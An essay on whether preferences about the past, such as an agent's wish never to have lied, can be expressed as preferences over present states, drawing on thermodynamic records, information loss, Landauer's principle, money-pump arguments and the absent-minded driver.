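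In 2024, Wolpert and Jens Kipper revised this scheme and distinguished three types of memory. Two can give information about the past or the future. For example, an astronomer who knows where the planets are now can calculate both past and future eclipses. The third type relies on a ready state, and every example Wolpert and Kipper know of uses the second law and gives information only about the past.

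This leaves open whether a memory that produces no heat could be a record of the future. Mlodinow and Brun (2013), in *On the Relation between the Psychological and Thermodynamic Arrows of Time*, argue that it couldn't, even if the memory is completely reversible. For example, a frictionless counter on a turnstile starts at 0 and reaches 57 after 57 people have come in. A film of this played backwards shows the counter starting at 57 and reaching 0 after 57 people have walked out backwards. The starting number is correct in advance, but only because somebody matched it to events that hadn't happened yet. If one more person came through, it would be wrong. Mlodinow and Brun's principle is that a memory should not need this kind of fine-tuning to what it records. They add that small disturbances don't change the direction in which entropy rises. *Information dynamics and the arrow of time*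 is sceptical of deriving the direction of memory from the second law, because it finds that the law alone is not enough.

The case for the Past Hypothesis is also circular. Our evidence for it consists of records, such as telescope images and laboratory notebooks, and we trust records because we accept something like the Past Hypothesis. A sceptic could say that the notebooks, and our memories of reading them, formed by chance from a universe in equilibrium. (Physicists call an observer with such accidental memories a Boltzmann brain.) In 2025, Wolpert, Rovelli and Jordan Scharnhorst examined this problem by modelling the universe's entropy as a random process that looks the same in both directions of time. If you fix only today's entropy, then entropy was probably higher in the past, and our records are probably accidents. If you instead fix a low value at the beginning, the second law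 follows. They conclude that the process doesn't determine which moments to fix, so the choice is a separate assumption, and the two positions are equally legitimate in this respect.

I don't think this is a reason to stop trusting notebooks, but it does show a difference between the two ways of learning about the past. Someone who knew the complete microstate and the reversible laws could work out whether the agent lied without assuming anything about the early universe. Footprints and photographs are evidence of the past only if we add an assumption about the early universe.

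### How many traces an event leaves

David Lewis made the best-known case that the present is full of traces of the past. In 1979 he imagined President Nixon pressing the button that would start a nuclear war. Nixon leaves fingerprints on the button, a tape records the click, light carries an image of his finger out of the window, and the wire is slightly warmer than before. Lewis claimed that many separate sets of these traces each imply, together with the laws of nature, that Nixon pressed the button. Before he presses it, hardly any separate sets of facts imply that he will.

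If Lewis were right, an agent could lose most of the evidence and still recover the event with certainty. Adam Elga showed in 2001 that this claim is too strong. In Elga's example, Gretta cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00, and by 8:05 it is cooked. If we run the complete state at 8:05 backwards, the egg uncooks and jumps back into its shell, which requires an enormous number of molecules to move in exact coordination. If we first change the state slightly in one small region, the coordination fails, and the egg just stays in the pan as we follow it back. In this second history Gretta never cracked the egg, yet almost everything at 8:05, including the shell in the bin and her memory of breakfast, is the same as in the first.

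So Gretta's memory and the shell, even combined with the laws, don't imply that she cracked an egg. They make it overwhelmingly likely if the universe began with low entropy. Lewis was still right that events typically leave many traces, and historians and detectives need only this weaker claim.

When light bounces off an object, the object's position affects where the light goes, so each small part of the scattered light can contain a record of that position. Jess Riedel and Wojciech Zurek calculated that a grain of dust a thousandth of a millimetre across leaves about 100 million such records after a microsecond in sunlight. In 2016 Riedel, Zurek and Michael Zwolak extended the idea from positions to histories. Quantum theory allows many incompatible ways of dividing what happened into sequences of events, most of which look nothing like ordinary history. They propose that the objective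 past consists of the sequences that many separate parts of the environment have recorded. Several observers can each examine a different part and agree about what happened, without disturbing one another's evidence.

These records are plentiful but hard to collect. Much of the light escapes into space, and most of the rest soon turns into heat. So an event can have millions of records for a fraction of a second and none that anyone can read a year later.

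### A bit that sometimes flips

To see how quickly a single record can become useless, suppose that a fair coin decides whether a bit starts as 0 or 1. At each step it flips with probability 0.1. After $n$ steps it differs from its starting value if it has flipped an odd number of times, which happens with probability

$$q_n = \frac{1 - 0.8^n}{2}.$$

The amount of information that the present bit carries about the starting bit, called their mutual information, is

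$$I_n = 1 + q_n\log_2 q_n + (1-q_n)\log_2(1-q_n).$$

One bit means that you can read off the answer, and zero means that you might as well guess.

| Steps | Chance that the bit is still right | Information about the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 bit |
| 1 | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 82% | 0.32 bits |
| 5 | 66% | 0.08 bits |
| 10 | 55% | 0.008 bits |
| 20 | 51% | 0.0001 bits |

After the first few steps, each step removes about 36% of the remaining information. The amount never reaches zero, but after 20 steps too little of a single bit is left to be useful.

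No clever analysis can reverse the decline. Suppose that $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, as today's bit depends on the first one only through yesterday's. We can split up what $Y$ and $Z$ together reveal about $X$ in two ways:

$$I(X;Y) + I(X;Z \mid Y) = I(X;Z) + I(X;Y \mid Z).$$

The second term on the left is zero, because once you know $Y$, $Z$ tells you nothing more about $X$. The second term on the right can't be negative. Therefore

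$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

Nothing you do to a record, including copying it, restoring it or feeding it to a computer, can increase the information it carries about the past. This is the data-processing inequality. You can only get more information by finding another source.

Information disappears in this model, even though reversible laws preserve all of it, because the model leaves out whatever causes the flips. If somebody had counted the flips, an even number would mean that the present bit is right and an odd number that it is wrong. After many steps, the bit or the count alone is nearly useless, but together they give the answer, like the message and the key of the one-time pad. In the physical world, the count would be spread through the motion of air molecules and escaped light, where it is part of the microstate but isn't a record.

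In 2014, the philosopher Elliott Sober and the mathematician Mike Steel studied the same kind of loss in evolution. They used a standard model of a fixed-size population in which one organism reproduces at each step and another dies. The present always contains less information about the past as time goes on, but some processes destroy that information faster than others. If natural selection pushes every population towards the same useful trait, finding that trait today reveals little about the ancestors. Sober and Steel connect this with Darwin's view that similarities with no adaptive purpose are better evidence of common descent. Similarly, if everybody the agent worked with had a reason to say that it was honest, their agreement would be weak evidence that it was.

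### Many copies and shared mistakes

Suppose that 101 people each write down the starting bit correctly, and each copy then flips independently with probability 0.1 at every step. After five steps, each copy is right with probability 0.66, so we expect about 67 to be right, give or take about 5. The majority is wrong only if at least 51 copies are wrong, so although each record is poor, the majority is right about 99.97% of the time.

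This depends on the copies going wrong independently. Suppose there is only one record for the first step, then 101 people copy it and the copies change independently over the next four steps. A majority vote recovers the copied record almost perfectly, but that record was already wrong with probability 0.1, so the vote is wrong about 10% of the time. A million copies would do no better. By the data-processing inequality, the copies together can't carry more than the 0.53 bits that the record carried when it was copied. If every flip has a common cause that affects all the copies at once, 101 copies carry exactly as much information as one.

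Historians don't count twenty chronicles that all rely on one lost chronicle as twenty witnesses. Twenty letters kept in the same basement aren't independent records either, because one flood could destroy them all.

Continual copying has a more surprising effect. Suppose that every record produces $b$ copies at each step, and that each new copy differs from its parent with probability $p$. Mathematicians have proved that the information about the first record survives indefinitely if

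$$b\,(1-2p)^2 > 1,$$

and dies away otherwise. With two copies per record and $p = 0.1$, the left-hand side is 1.28, so some of the information lasts for ever. If $p$ rises to 0.15, it falls to 0.98, and the information is eventually lost even though the number of records keeps doubling. (Sober and Steel similarly found that the branching of an evolutionary tree affects how much the present reveals about the past.) Of course, nothing can keep doubling for long. After 100 steps there would be about $10^{30}$ records.

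### Events that might leave no record at all

The physicist Lorenzo Maccone suggested in 2009 that entropy sometimes falls, but that whenever it does, the process also erases all records of the decrease. We would then only remember entropy rising, and would mistake this for a law.

The simplest case has an observer $B$ and a system $A$ that together form a closed quantum system in a definite joint state. The two parts then always have equal entropy, and the mutual information between them is

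$$I(A{:}B) = S(A) + S(B) - S(AB) = 2S(A),$$

because the entropy of the whole, $S(AB)$, is zero. If the entropy of $A$ falls, its correlation with $B$ has to fall by twice as much. For example, two qubits in the state $|\Phi^+\rangle$ each have one bit of entropy and share two bits of mutual information. An operation that returns both to $|0\rangle$ reduces all of these to zero, so afterwards $B$ has no trace of what $A$ was like.

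Maccone's argument concerns cases where entropy falls without going somewhere else, so a refrigerator isn't a counterexample. It lowers the entropy of the food but pumps more entropy into the kitchen as heat. David Jennings and Terry Rudolph published a better objection in 2010. Quantum mutual information includes correlations that no ordinary record could use. For instance, two qubits can share two bits of it, but measurements on them can reveal at most one bit of agreement. The total can therefore fall while the part that works as a record grows. Jennings and Rudolph gave an example in which an entropy-lowering event leaves a better classical record than before, so Maccone's claim can't be true in general.

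Even if Maccone's claim were true, it would have little bearing on the agent's honesty, because a conversation at a party raises entropy. It also wouldn't create a gap in the complete microstate. Maccone assumes that the whole world evolves reversibly, so the complete state would still determine the history, even if no record revealed it.

### A book read every year for a thousand years

The thousand-year book example in Ngo's *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* is a hard test for records because a single year without a reader would leave the preference unsatisfied.

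Suppose somebody does read it every year, and that evidence of each year's reading survives to the end with probability $\rho$, independently of the other years. The chance of having evidence for all thousand years is $\rho^{1000}$. This is about 1 in 23,000 if $\rho$ is 99%, and 37% if $\rho$ is 99.9%. For a 99% chance of a complete set, each year's evidence must survive with a probability of about 99.999%.

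A popular book leaves many traces in a year, such as receipts, library loans, reviews, quotations and notes in margins. If each trace has only a 1% chance of surviving, independently of the others, about 1,150 traces a year are enough for a 99.999% chance that at least one from that year survives. A bestseller could easily leave that many, but a book with one reader a year, who borrows it from a friend and never mentions it, could not.

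People also don't need separate evidence for each year. Nobody has a list of who read the *Iliad* in each year since 1026. But we know that Byzantine schools taught it, that scribes kept copying it, and that the scholar Eustathius wrote an enormous commentary on it in the twelfth century. Later there were printed editions and universities. It would be bizarre if everybody had stopped reading it for a year and then started again, so we can be confident that somebody read it every year. We are confident because we know how schools and libraries work, and we could still be confident if nearly every individual record were lost.

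Ngo is therefore right that the large-scale state of the world need not contain the answer, and for an obscure book it probably won't. But I think he overstates the point when he says there is no single moment when it contains enough information. For a famous book there may be many such moments. Someone could also create one by paying librarians to check every year and sign a register, but the register would have to be exceptionally reliable. If the entry for the first year had a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping between "read" and "not read" each year, it would carry only about 0.013 bits after a thousand years.

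### Looking for a lie that left no trace

The agent that prefers never to lie needs evidence that it hasn't lied. Such evidence is harder to find than evidence of readers. Honesty doesn't usually leave a distinctive mark, so the agent has to rely on the absence of any trace of a lie.

The flipping bit is too pessimistic a model here, since traces of lies often disappear but seldom appear by accident. Suppose instead that a lie leaves a mark with a 10% chance of vanishing at each step, and that no mark appears without a lie. After five steps, the mark survives with probability 0.59. Finding it proves that the agent lied. If the chance of a lie was 50% to begin with, finding nothing lowers it to 29%. On average, looking for the mark after five steps provides 0.39 bits of information about whether the agent lied, compared with 0.08 for the bit that flips both ways.

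How much the absence of a mark tells us depends on how likely a mark was to survive. In general, if the chance of a lie was $\pi$ and a trace of it would have survived with probability $d$, then finding nothing changes the chance to

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{1-\pi d}.$$

For a false statement in a published report, $d$ may be close to 1, and finding nothing after a proper search is good evidence of honesty. For the remark at the party, $d$ is practically zero, because only one person heard it and that person is dead. When $d = 0$, the formula gives back $\pi$, so nobody can learn anything about the remark by searching the records at midnight.

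Records are much more likely to expose a habitual liar than someone who lies once. If each lie independently has a 1% chance of leaving a trace that lasts until the deadline, the chance that at least one of $m$ lies leaves such a trace is $1 - 0.99^m$. This is 1% for a single lie, 63% for a hundred and over 99% for five hundred. However, the agent's utility function distinguishes only between no lies and one or more.

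Even a recording of the party might not show whether the agent lied, because that depends on what the agent believed, and the recording would contain only what it said. Someone who played the recording in 2050 would hear the agent tell its neighbour that it had enjoyed her party, but would still have to find out whether it had.

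## Adding the agent's own memory

Unlike a recording of the party, the agent's own memory could show whether the agent believed what it told the neighbour, at least until it forgets. Memory also affects what the agent does next, which most records don't.

An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. Its memory is an arrangement of matter in a brain or a computer, so a complete description of the present includes it. Models of decision-making often leave memory out of the state. In the standard model of an agent that sees only part of its world (a partially observable Markov decision process), the state describes the agent's surroundings, and the agent's past observations are kept separately.

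In a footnote to *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, Ngo argues that memories have to be part of the state when we discuss coherence. Otherwise, going from a good state to a bad one and back to learn something would count as incoherent. Suppose a woman leaves her warm house, walks through the rain to read a bus timetable and walks home again. If the state is only her location, she ends in the state she started in and has gained nothing by getting wet. If the state also includes her memory, she ends in a new one because she now knows when the bus leaves, and that may well be worth the walk.

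### What the traveller's memories protect him from

The same addition helps the traveller who pays to go round the bay. Because his new memories put him in $F'$ rather than $F$ when he comes home, his three purchases require only

$$u(F) < u(J) < u(B) < u(F').$$

This is an ordinary ranking. If he goes round again, he ends in $F''$ with memories of two trips, and the ranking gets three more terms. As long as he keeps his memories, we could watch him for years without seeing a contradiction.

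But he could still have incoherent preferences. Suppose we ask him on Monday morning where he would like to be that night, and offer the cities two at a time. He picks San Jose over San Francisco, Berkeley over San Jose, and San Francisco over Berkeley. He has the same memories when he answers all three questions, and each city means the same thing each time, so his preferences form a real cycle. We can't observe it in his travels because he can spend Monday night in only one place.

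*A confusion about preference orderings*, an online discussion, suggests that people often rank things that last longer than a moment, such as staying in one state indefinitely or spending a while in one state and then moving to another. The argument against circular preferences therefore needs an assumption about how the agent's preferences are structured.

### Money pumps and memory

A money pump is a series of trades, each attractive to the agent, that leaves it with what it had at the start but less money. The 2024 forum post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questioned why an agent would accept every trade. An agent could look ahead at all the trades, plan for a result in which it hasn't paid for nothing, and stick to that plan. It might have to refuse a trade it would otherwise have liked, but nobody could money-pump it.

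The post was about Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), which defends the conditions of expected utility theory. Gustafsson agrees that the traditional pump fails against an agent that knows what is coming. He replaces it with one that he calls the Upfront Money Pump. We can try it on the diner who prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He has a mushroom slice, and he knows that the waiter will make up to three offers:

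1. Pay a penny and keep the mushroom slice, with no more offers.
2. If he refuses, swap it for onion, with no more offers.
3. If he refuses again, swap it for pineapple or keep the mushroom.

The diner reasons backwards. At the third offer he would take the pineapple, so the second offer amounts to a choice between onion and pineapple, and he would take the onion. The first offer then becomes a choice between onion and mushroom minus a penny. Mushroom is worth more than a penny extra to him over onion, so he pays. He could have kept the same slice for free by refusing all three offers.

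He pays at the first offer, before there is anything to remember, so a good memory is not enough to save him. He would also have to know that he would refuse the pineapple at the third offer because he had planned to, even though he would prefer it by then. Gustafsson rules this out with Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.

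The forum post treated this principle as an assumption that agents have no memory. Gustafsson rejected a similar reading in online comments on a proposal about agents that can't compare some of their options. He said his objection had nothing to do with poor memory. An agent may remember that it could have had something better, but this gives it no reason to turn down the best thing it can get now. In his book, he compares the lost opportunity to a sunk cost.

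The best reply on behalf of memory is that the diner may care about having missed a free slice. He might treat "mushroom less a penny, when I could have kept it for free" as a separate outcome and rank it below onion, in which case he refuses the first offer and the pump stops. Gustafsson answers that if agents may separate outcomes in any way they like, no sequence of choices can violate any requirement of rationality. Shah's robot, which maximises a utility function by twitching, illustrates the same problem. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as the same exactly when rationality requires the agent to be indifferent between them. He argues that rationality requires indifference to having missed a free slice, and he acknowledges that a purely formal theory would not include this kind of restriction.

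This is a good answer to a diner whose only complaint is that he dislikes being pumped. It is much weaker against the traveller who enjoys the trip or the agent that minds having lied. These two care about what they did, whereas the diner cares about an option he didn't take. Showing that they are incoherent would require a separate argument that rational agents must be indifferent to their own past actions.

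One participant answered the forum post by calling the appeal to memory "fighting the hypothetical". They argued that nobody can money-pump an agent that never faces a new choice, but we still have to decide whether to describe it as ranking outcomes, and the memoryless case is a simple problem that makes this issue clear. Another participant replied that people would also describe an agent that optimises whole histories as trying to achieve things in the world, and that we learn much less about such an agent from money pumps. Both points seem right. Money pumps are a reason to rank outcomes without cycles, but they don't settle how much of the past an outcome includes.

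### Splitting a state in two

Wentworth's *Why Subagents?* (2019) gives a procedure for agents whose preferences depend on how they reached their present state. His example is someone who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but the reverse after coming from Philadelphia. We split "New York" into "New York, from Washington" and "New York, from Philadelphia", and do the same wherever else the route matters. This gives a larger set of states, some of which look identical from outside, and the agent's preferences among them no longer depend on the route. Wentworth calls the extra detail hidden state, and memory is an obvious place to keep it.

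The agent's preferences among these fuller states still must not form a cycle, or the agent will pay to go around it. Splitting states therefore removes an apparent inconsistency only if what the agent wants depends on the route it took.

The agent that prefers never to lie needs a split of this kind. Suppose the neighbour holds another party in 2032 and asks the same question. If the agent has never lied, a lie would reduce its utility from 1 to 0, so it has a strong reason to be tactful and truthful. If it remembers lying in 2031, its utility is 0 whatever it says, and this preference gives it no reason to be honest. The room and the question are the same in both cases, but the agent's memory differs by one bit, which records whether it has lied.

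An agent that forgets whether it has lied regains its reason to be honest. If it thinks there is a probability $\pi$ that it has lied before, staying honest from now on has an expected utility of $1-\pi$, and lying has an expected utility of 0. It should therefore stay honest unless it is certain that it has already lied.

Wentworth says that an agent can't have a preference between two hidden states if it has no way to get from one to the other. By that definition, the agent in 2032 has no preference between never having lied and having lied once, because the definition covers only the moves open to the agent now. On the evening of the first party, the agent could still have reached either state, and it preferred never having lied. An account based only on present moves would leave out the one thing this agent cares about.

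Whether a state is hidden also depends on what the description includes. Wentworth's main example is a financial market, whose behaviour at given prices depends on how wealth is distributed among the traders. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* objects that this only looks like hidden state to someone who counts total resources and ignores who owns them. If the description lists each trader's holdings, the state is no longer hidden. Similarly, the agent's behaviour in 2032 depends on its history if we describe only the room, but not if we also describe its memory.

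### How many pasts a memory can separate

A memory, like the ring of five places, can separate no more histories than it has states, so $M$ bits can separate at most $2^M$. This limit defeats the traveller's defence. Suppose he remembers only how many laps he has made, in a ten-bit counter that returns to 0 after 1,023. After 1,024 laps and $153,600 in fares, he is in San Francisco with the counter at 0, as he was at the start. If a state consists of his place and his memory, his 3,072 purchases form a closed loop of inequalities, and no utility function on those states can satisfy them all.

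Ngo anticipated a counterexample based on memory loss and replied that anyone who worries about such technicalities will also have to deal with reversible physics. After 1,024 laps, the rest of the world has not returned to its earlier state, so the complete states still differ. The traveller can escape the loop by caring about those differences, but he can't use them when he decides whether to buy another ticket.

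### The absent-minded driver

An agent can also forget something it needs to know. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) imagine a man in a bar planning his drive home along a motorway. The first exit leads to a dangerous area (worth 0 to him), and the second leads home (worth 4). If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel (worth 1). The exits look the same, and he knows that when he reaches one, he won't remember whether he has already passed the other.

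An agent has perfect recall if, in any two histories that look the same to it now, it made the same earlier observations and took the same earlier actions. The driver's memory fails more severely, because he can't tell a history from an earlier part of that same history. Piccione and Rubinstein call this absentmindedness.

He can't plan to drive past the first exit and take the second, because he would have to do different things in situations that he can't tell apart. If he always exits he gets 0, and if he always continues he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability $p$ at each exit, his expected payoff is

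$$(1-p)\cdot 0 + p(1-p)\cdot 4 + p^2\cdot 1 = 4p - 3p^2.$$

This is highest when $4 - 6p = 0$, so he should continue with probability $2/3$, which gives an expected payoff of $4/3$. Tossing a fair coin at each exit would give 1.25. With a single bit of memory that changes when he passes the first exit, he would get home every time and receive 4, which is $8/3$ more than the best he can expect without it.

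The complete present always contains the information the driver lacks, which is whether he is at the first exit or the second. At the second exit, for instance, the car has less fuel and a higher odometer reading. Piccione and Rubinstein exclude such aids by assumption. Passing the first exit and taking it are histories with very different prospects, but the driver can't base his choice on which exit he has reached.

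Piccione and Rubinstein thought that the example was a paradox. Suppose the driver adopts the best plan and then arrives at an exit. He always reaches the first exit, and he reaches the second two thirds of the time, so he should believe that he is at the first with probability

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + 2/3} = 0.6.$$

If he now chooses a new $p$ for this exit and any later one, his expected payoff is

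$$\alpha\,(4p - 3p^2) + (1-\alpha)(4 - 3p),$$

which is highest at $p = 1/3$. He has learned nothing that he didn't expect, and he still wants the same things, but he seems to have a reason to abandon his plan.

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that planning at the bar and acting on the road involve different considerations but do not conflict. At an exit, the driver controls only the turn in front of him. Suppose he takes it for granted that he continues with probability $2/3$ at the other exit. If he is at the first exit, continuing is worth $\tfrac13\cdot 4 + \tfrac23\cdot 1 = 2$ and exiting is worth 0. If he is at the second, continuing is worth 1 and exiting is worth 4. On average,

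$$\text{continue: } 0.6\cdot 2 + 0.4\cdot 1 = 1.6, \qquad \text{exit: } 0.6\cdot 0 + 0.4\cdot 4 = 1.6.$$

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. In *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox* (1997), Piccione and Rubinstein answered their critics by repeating that they had aimed to expose problems in the usual model of forgetful agents. Aumann, Hart and Perry seem to have the better argument on the narrower question of whether the driver must contradict himself. Neither side disputes how much the lost bit is worth.

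### Where a forgotten bit goes

Suppose the agent keeps a single bit that records whether it has ever lied, and in 2035 a technician resets the bit to 0, whatever its value was before. Under reversible laws, the information about the old value has to move into the surroundings.

We can work out roughly what the move costs by counting. Say the surroundings could have been in any of $W$ microstates. Before the reset the bit could have had either value, which gives $2W$ possibilities for the bit and surroundings together. Afterwards the bit is 0 in all of them, so the surroundings need at least $2W$ microstates of their own. Their entropy must rise by at least $k\ln 2$, and at temperature $T$ this means that they receive heat of at least

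$$Q = kT\ln 2.$$

This is Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer proposed in 1961. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) gives the minimum at room temperature as about $2.9\times10^{-21}$ joules per bit, roughly a seventh of the energy of one infrared photon from the neighbour's wall. Wiping a list with one bit for each of the agent's 876,600 remarks would have to release only about $2.5\times10^{-15}$ joules, an eight-billionth of the sound energy of the remark at the party.

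Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015), in *Information and thermodynamics*, tested the limit with a memory made from one microscopic particle in a trap with two wells. The well the particle occupied represented the bit. The average heat they measured when erasing the bit levelled off at Landauer's minimum as they slowed the erasure.

The principle doesn't apply to every bit that an agent clears. If the agent has a second copy, it can clear the first by flipping it whenever the copy is 1. This step is reversible because the copy still differs between the two pasts, so in theory it need not produce any heat. Frank (2019), in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*, argues that the increase in entropy comes from losing correlations. A purely random bit is already entropy, and moving it into the surroundings need not increase the total. But the agent's bit is correlated with what the agent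 did. When a reset pushes it into the surroundings, molecular motion keeps scrambling it, and observers who can't follow every molecule can no longer track its correlation with the lie.

The principle has critics, and part of the dispute concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that seems to violate the second law of thermodynamics by sorting gas molecules. Charles Bennett argued that the demon could measure the molecules without producing entropy but would have to produce entropy when it erased its memory. *Maxwell's Demon* (2026) discusses objections to the claim about measurement. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, defends the principle while granting that it is in a sense a restatement of the second law. The dispute is about how much entropy is produced, so its outcome matters little here. If the laws are reversible, the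 difference between having lied and not having lied remains in the complete present after the reset, however much entropy the reset produces. But the difference is no longer in the agent, so nothing the agent does later can depend on it unless the agent finds another record.

### Playing the song and remembering it

Shah's musician wants to have really played the whole song, and a false belief that he has played it won't do. We can compare him with a second musician who only wants to end the evening remembering that he played it all:

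| What happened | What he remembers | Value to the first musician | Value to the second musician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Played the whole song | Playing it all | 1 | 1 |
| Played the whole song | Nothing | 1 | 0 |
| Played only the last note | Playing it all | 0 | 1 |
| Played only the last note | Only the last note | 0 | 0 |

The second musician has a preference about the state of his own memory. The first musician's preference can't be a function of his memory, because the first and third rows have the same memory but different values. His preference can still be a function of the complete present, because if the laws are reversible, a true memory of the song and a false one belong to different microstates.

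As he plays the last note, the first musician is equally content in the first and third rows, since he believes the same thing in both. His preference affects what he chooses beforehand. He would perform the song rather than take a drug that would give him the memory of performing it, even if he knew that an anaesthetic would later erase his memory of the evening. The second musician might prefer the drug, which would save him the practice, and would see no point in a performance he would forget.

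The agent that prefers never to lie is like the first musician. By midnight on 1 January 2050 it has forgotten the party and may sincerely believe that it has always been honest, but its utility is 0. The preference could still guide the agent's choices, even if the agent can't tell later whether it was satisfied. Acting on it didn't require any memory of 2031, because when the neighbour asked about the party, the agent knew what it believed and what it was about to say.

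## Redrawing states by what the agent can tell apart

By midnight on 1 January 2050, the agent has forgotten what it told its neighbour, and no record it can find shows whether it lied. The complete microstate still depends on the remark, but the agent can't detect the difference. Microstates that an agent can't tell apart belong to the same macrostate, and physicists call this kind of grouping coarse-graining. When people talk about preferences over states, they usually mean something like macrostates, such as a house standing or a city being full of people. So we should also ask whether a preference about history is a preference about final macrostates.

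Write $M(h)$ for the macrostate in which a history $h$ ends. We need a function $w$ with $U(h) = w(M(h))$ for every history. Such a function exists exactly when any two histories that end in the same macrostate are equally good:

$$M(h) = M(g) \;\Rightarrow\; U(h) = U(g).$$

The rewriting in terms of microstates needed the same condition. Reversible laws guarantee it for microstates but not for macrostates, since an enormous number of histories end in each macrostate.

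A wish to own a house in ten years passes this test if the agent can tell whether it owns a house. The preference never to lie fails because a history that includes the lie at the party ends in the same macrostate as an honest one. It would still fail if the agent could detect every other lie.

### One extra bit on the ring

If the walker on the ring of five places can see only his place at the end, he can't rank five steps to the right above five steps to the left, because both end at 0. If he also has one bit that shows whether any step went left, five rights end at place 0 with the bit unset, and every other walk, including five lefts, ends with it set. The preference never to go left then passes the test, with a value of 1 for place 0 with the bit unset and 0 for everything else.

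The bit doesn't show when he went left. The walks LRRRR and RRRRL both end at place 3 with the bit set, so he still can't prefer a late left step to an early one. Another bit recording the direction of the first step would separate these two walks, but not RLRRR from RRRRL.

We can measure how much each description lets him care about by counting the divisions of the 32 walks into good and bad that pass the test. A division passes if it never splits a macrostate, so $n$ macrostates allow $2^n$ divisions.

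| What he can tell at the end | Final macrostates | Divisions that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Place | 5 | 32 |
| Place, and whether any step went left | 6 | 64 |
| Place, whether any step went left, and the first step | 10 | 1,024 |
| Place and the full log | 32 | about 4.3 billion |

The single bit also changes what a coherence theorem implies about him. By the argument of Wentworth and Lorell's *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (2024), a walker who steps right from every place at every time can't care where he ends up. Write $v(X,0)$ for the value of ending at place $X$ with the bit unset and $v(X,1)$ for ending there with it set. Once the bit is set, one step to the left still moves his final place by two, and the old chain of inequalities makes all five values $v(X,1)$ equal to some number $u$. But while the bit is unset, a left step also sets it, so his policy requires only

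$$v(X,0) \ge u \text{ for every place } X.$$

His behaviour therefore fits a preference for never having gone left, with $v(X,0) = 1$ and $u = 0$.

Another walker twitches, stepping right, left, right, left, right wherever he is and whatever the bit shows. Once the bit is set, all five places must again have the same value $u$. If the bit is unset before the last step, he steps right and keeps it unset, which requires $v(X,0) \ge u$. If it is unset one step earlier, he steps left and sets it, although he could have kept it unset by going right twice. That requires $u \ge v(X,0)$. All ten values are therefore equal, so the only preference about the place and the bit that fits his twitching is complete indifference. With the full log, he could want the log to read RLRLR.

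So a description can include something about the past without making every policy look sensible. One reader of *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* expected this to hold in general. The reader granted that states leave out some things an agent might care about, but argued that complete histories are too permissive because they allow visibly stupid AI systems. The reader therefore placed the right class of outcomes somewhere in between, and guessed that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem would keep most of its force there. Ngo replied that nobody had made that argument, and that an agent with moral rules might do best by violating the theorem's conditions. The ring supports the idea of an intermediate class, since the one-bit description allows the walker who always steps right and excludes the one who twitches. It doesn't show that an intermediate description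 of the real world would imply much about advanced AI.

### Choosing a plan without seeing the microstate

An agent can care about things it can't observe. A doctor who prescribes an antibiotic wants to kill bacteria she will never see, so she chooses the drug most likely to kill them. Similarly, the agent that prefers never to lie could care about the microstate at midnight and choose the actions most likely to lead to one it prefers.

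A plan $\pi$ specifies what the agent does after each possible series of observations. Given the agent's beliefs about everything it can't see, the plan leads to each history $h$ with some probability $P_\pi(h)$. The plan is therefore a lottery over histories, and the original and rewritten preferences give every such lottery the same expected value. This is still true if the agent learns something halfway through and updates its probabilities. The same choices are therefore always best under both preferences, even though the agent never sees a microstate.

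Suppose a tactful truth at the party would give the agent an 80% chance of reaching the midnight deadline without lying. Under the original preference, the truth is worth 0.8 and the lie is worth 0. To apply the rewritten preference, the agent would have to add up the probabilities of all the microstates at midnight that have an honest past. The total is 0.8 for the truth and 0 for the lie, since every microstate that can follow the lie has the lie in its past. The only practical way to find these totals is to think about the agent's future conversations, which is also how it would apply the original preference.

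The same method doesn't work with macrostates. Suppose the ring is icy, and each step goes the wrong way with probability 0.1 because of details in the ice that the walker can't see. He could try to go right every time or left every time.

| Plan | Chance that he never goes left | Chance that he ends at place 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Try to go right | 0.59049 | 0.59050 |
| Try to go left | 0.00001 | 0.59050 |

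A walker who wants never to go left has a good reason to choose the first plan, but one who cares only about reaching place 0 is indifferent, because both plans reach it equally often.

He might try giving place 0 the average value of the walks that end there. But under the first plan 99.998% of those walks never go left, and under the second about 0.002% don't. In general, the expected value of a plan is

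$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[U] = \sum_c P_\pi(c)\;\mathbb{E}_\pi[U \mid c],$$

where $c$ ranges over the final macrostates. The last factor depends on the plan as well as on the macrostate, so it isn't a fixed value for the macrostate. A microstate avoids this problem because its history is the same whichever plan led to it.

### What changes when the agent can't see everything

Byrnes made an exception for worlds where paths never merge. Wentworth replied that anyone who brings in microscopic physics also has to bring in uncertainty, because real agents never observe the full state. The right model would then be a partially observed decision process.

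The change greatly affects the theorem. Its proof works backwards from the end and gives each earlier state the value of the best final state the agent can reach from it. Wentworth and Lorell say that uncertainty about the present state "completely destroys the proof".

Two rooms that look alike show why. In one room, pushing a lever up wins a prize worth 1, and in the other, pushing it down does. Working backwards gives each room a value of 1, since the prize is within reach in both. But an agent that doesn't know which room it is in can't count on winning. If it believes with probability $p$ that it is in the room where up wins, the best it can expect is

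$$V(p) = \max(p,\; 1-p),$$

which is only one half when $p$ is one half. The value belongs to the agent's beliefs and not to the room. An agent that is completely unsure would give up as much as half the prize to find out where it is, and nothing in the original theorem corresponds to buying information.

Ngo mentions in a footnote that we could treat the agent's beliefs as the state. He prefers to keep the world's state separate because this makes the agent seem less detached from the world and, in particular, because it then makes more sense to ask what happens after the agent dies. This matters for an agent with a deadline. If somebody dismantles it in 2040, it has no beliefs at midnight in 2050, but it is still true or false that the agent never lied.

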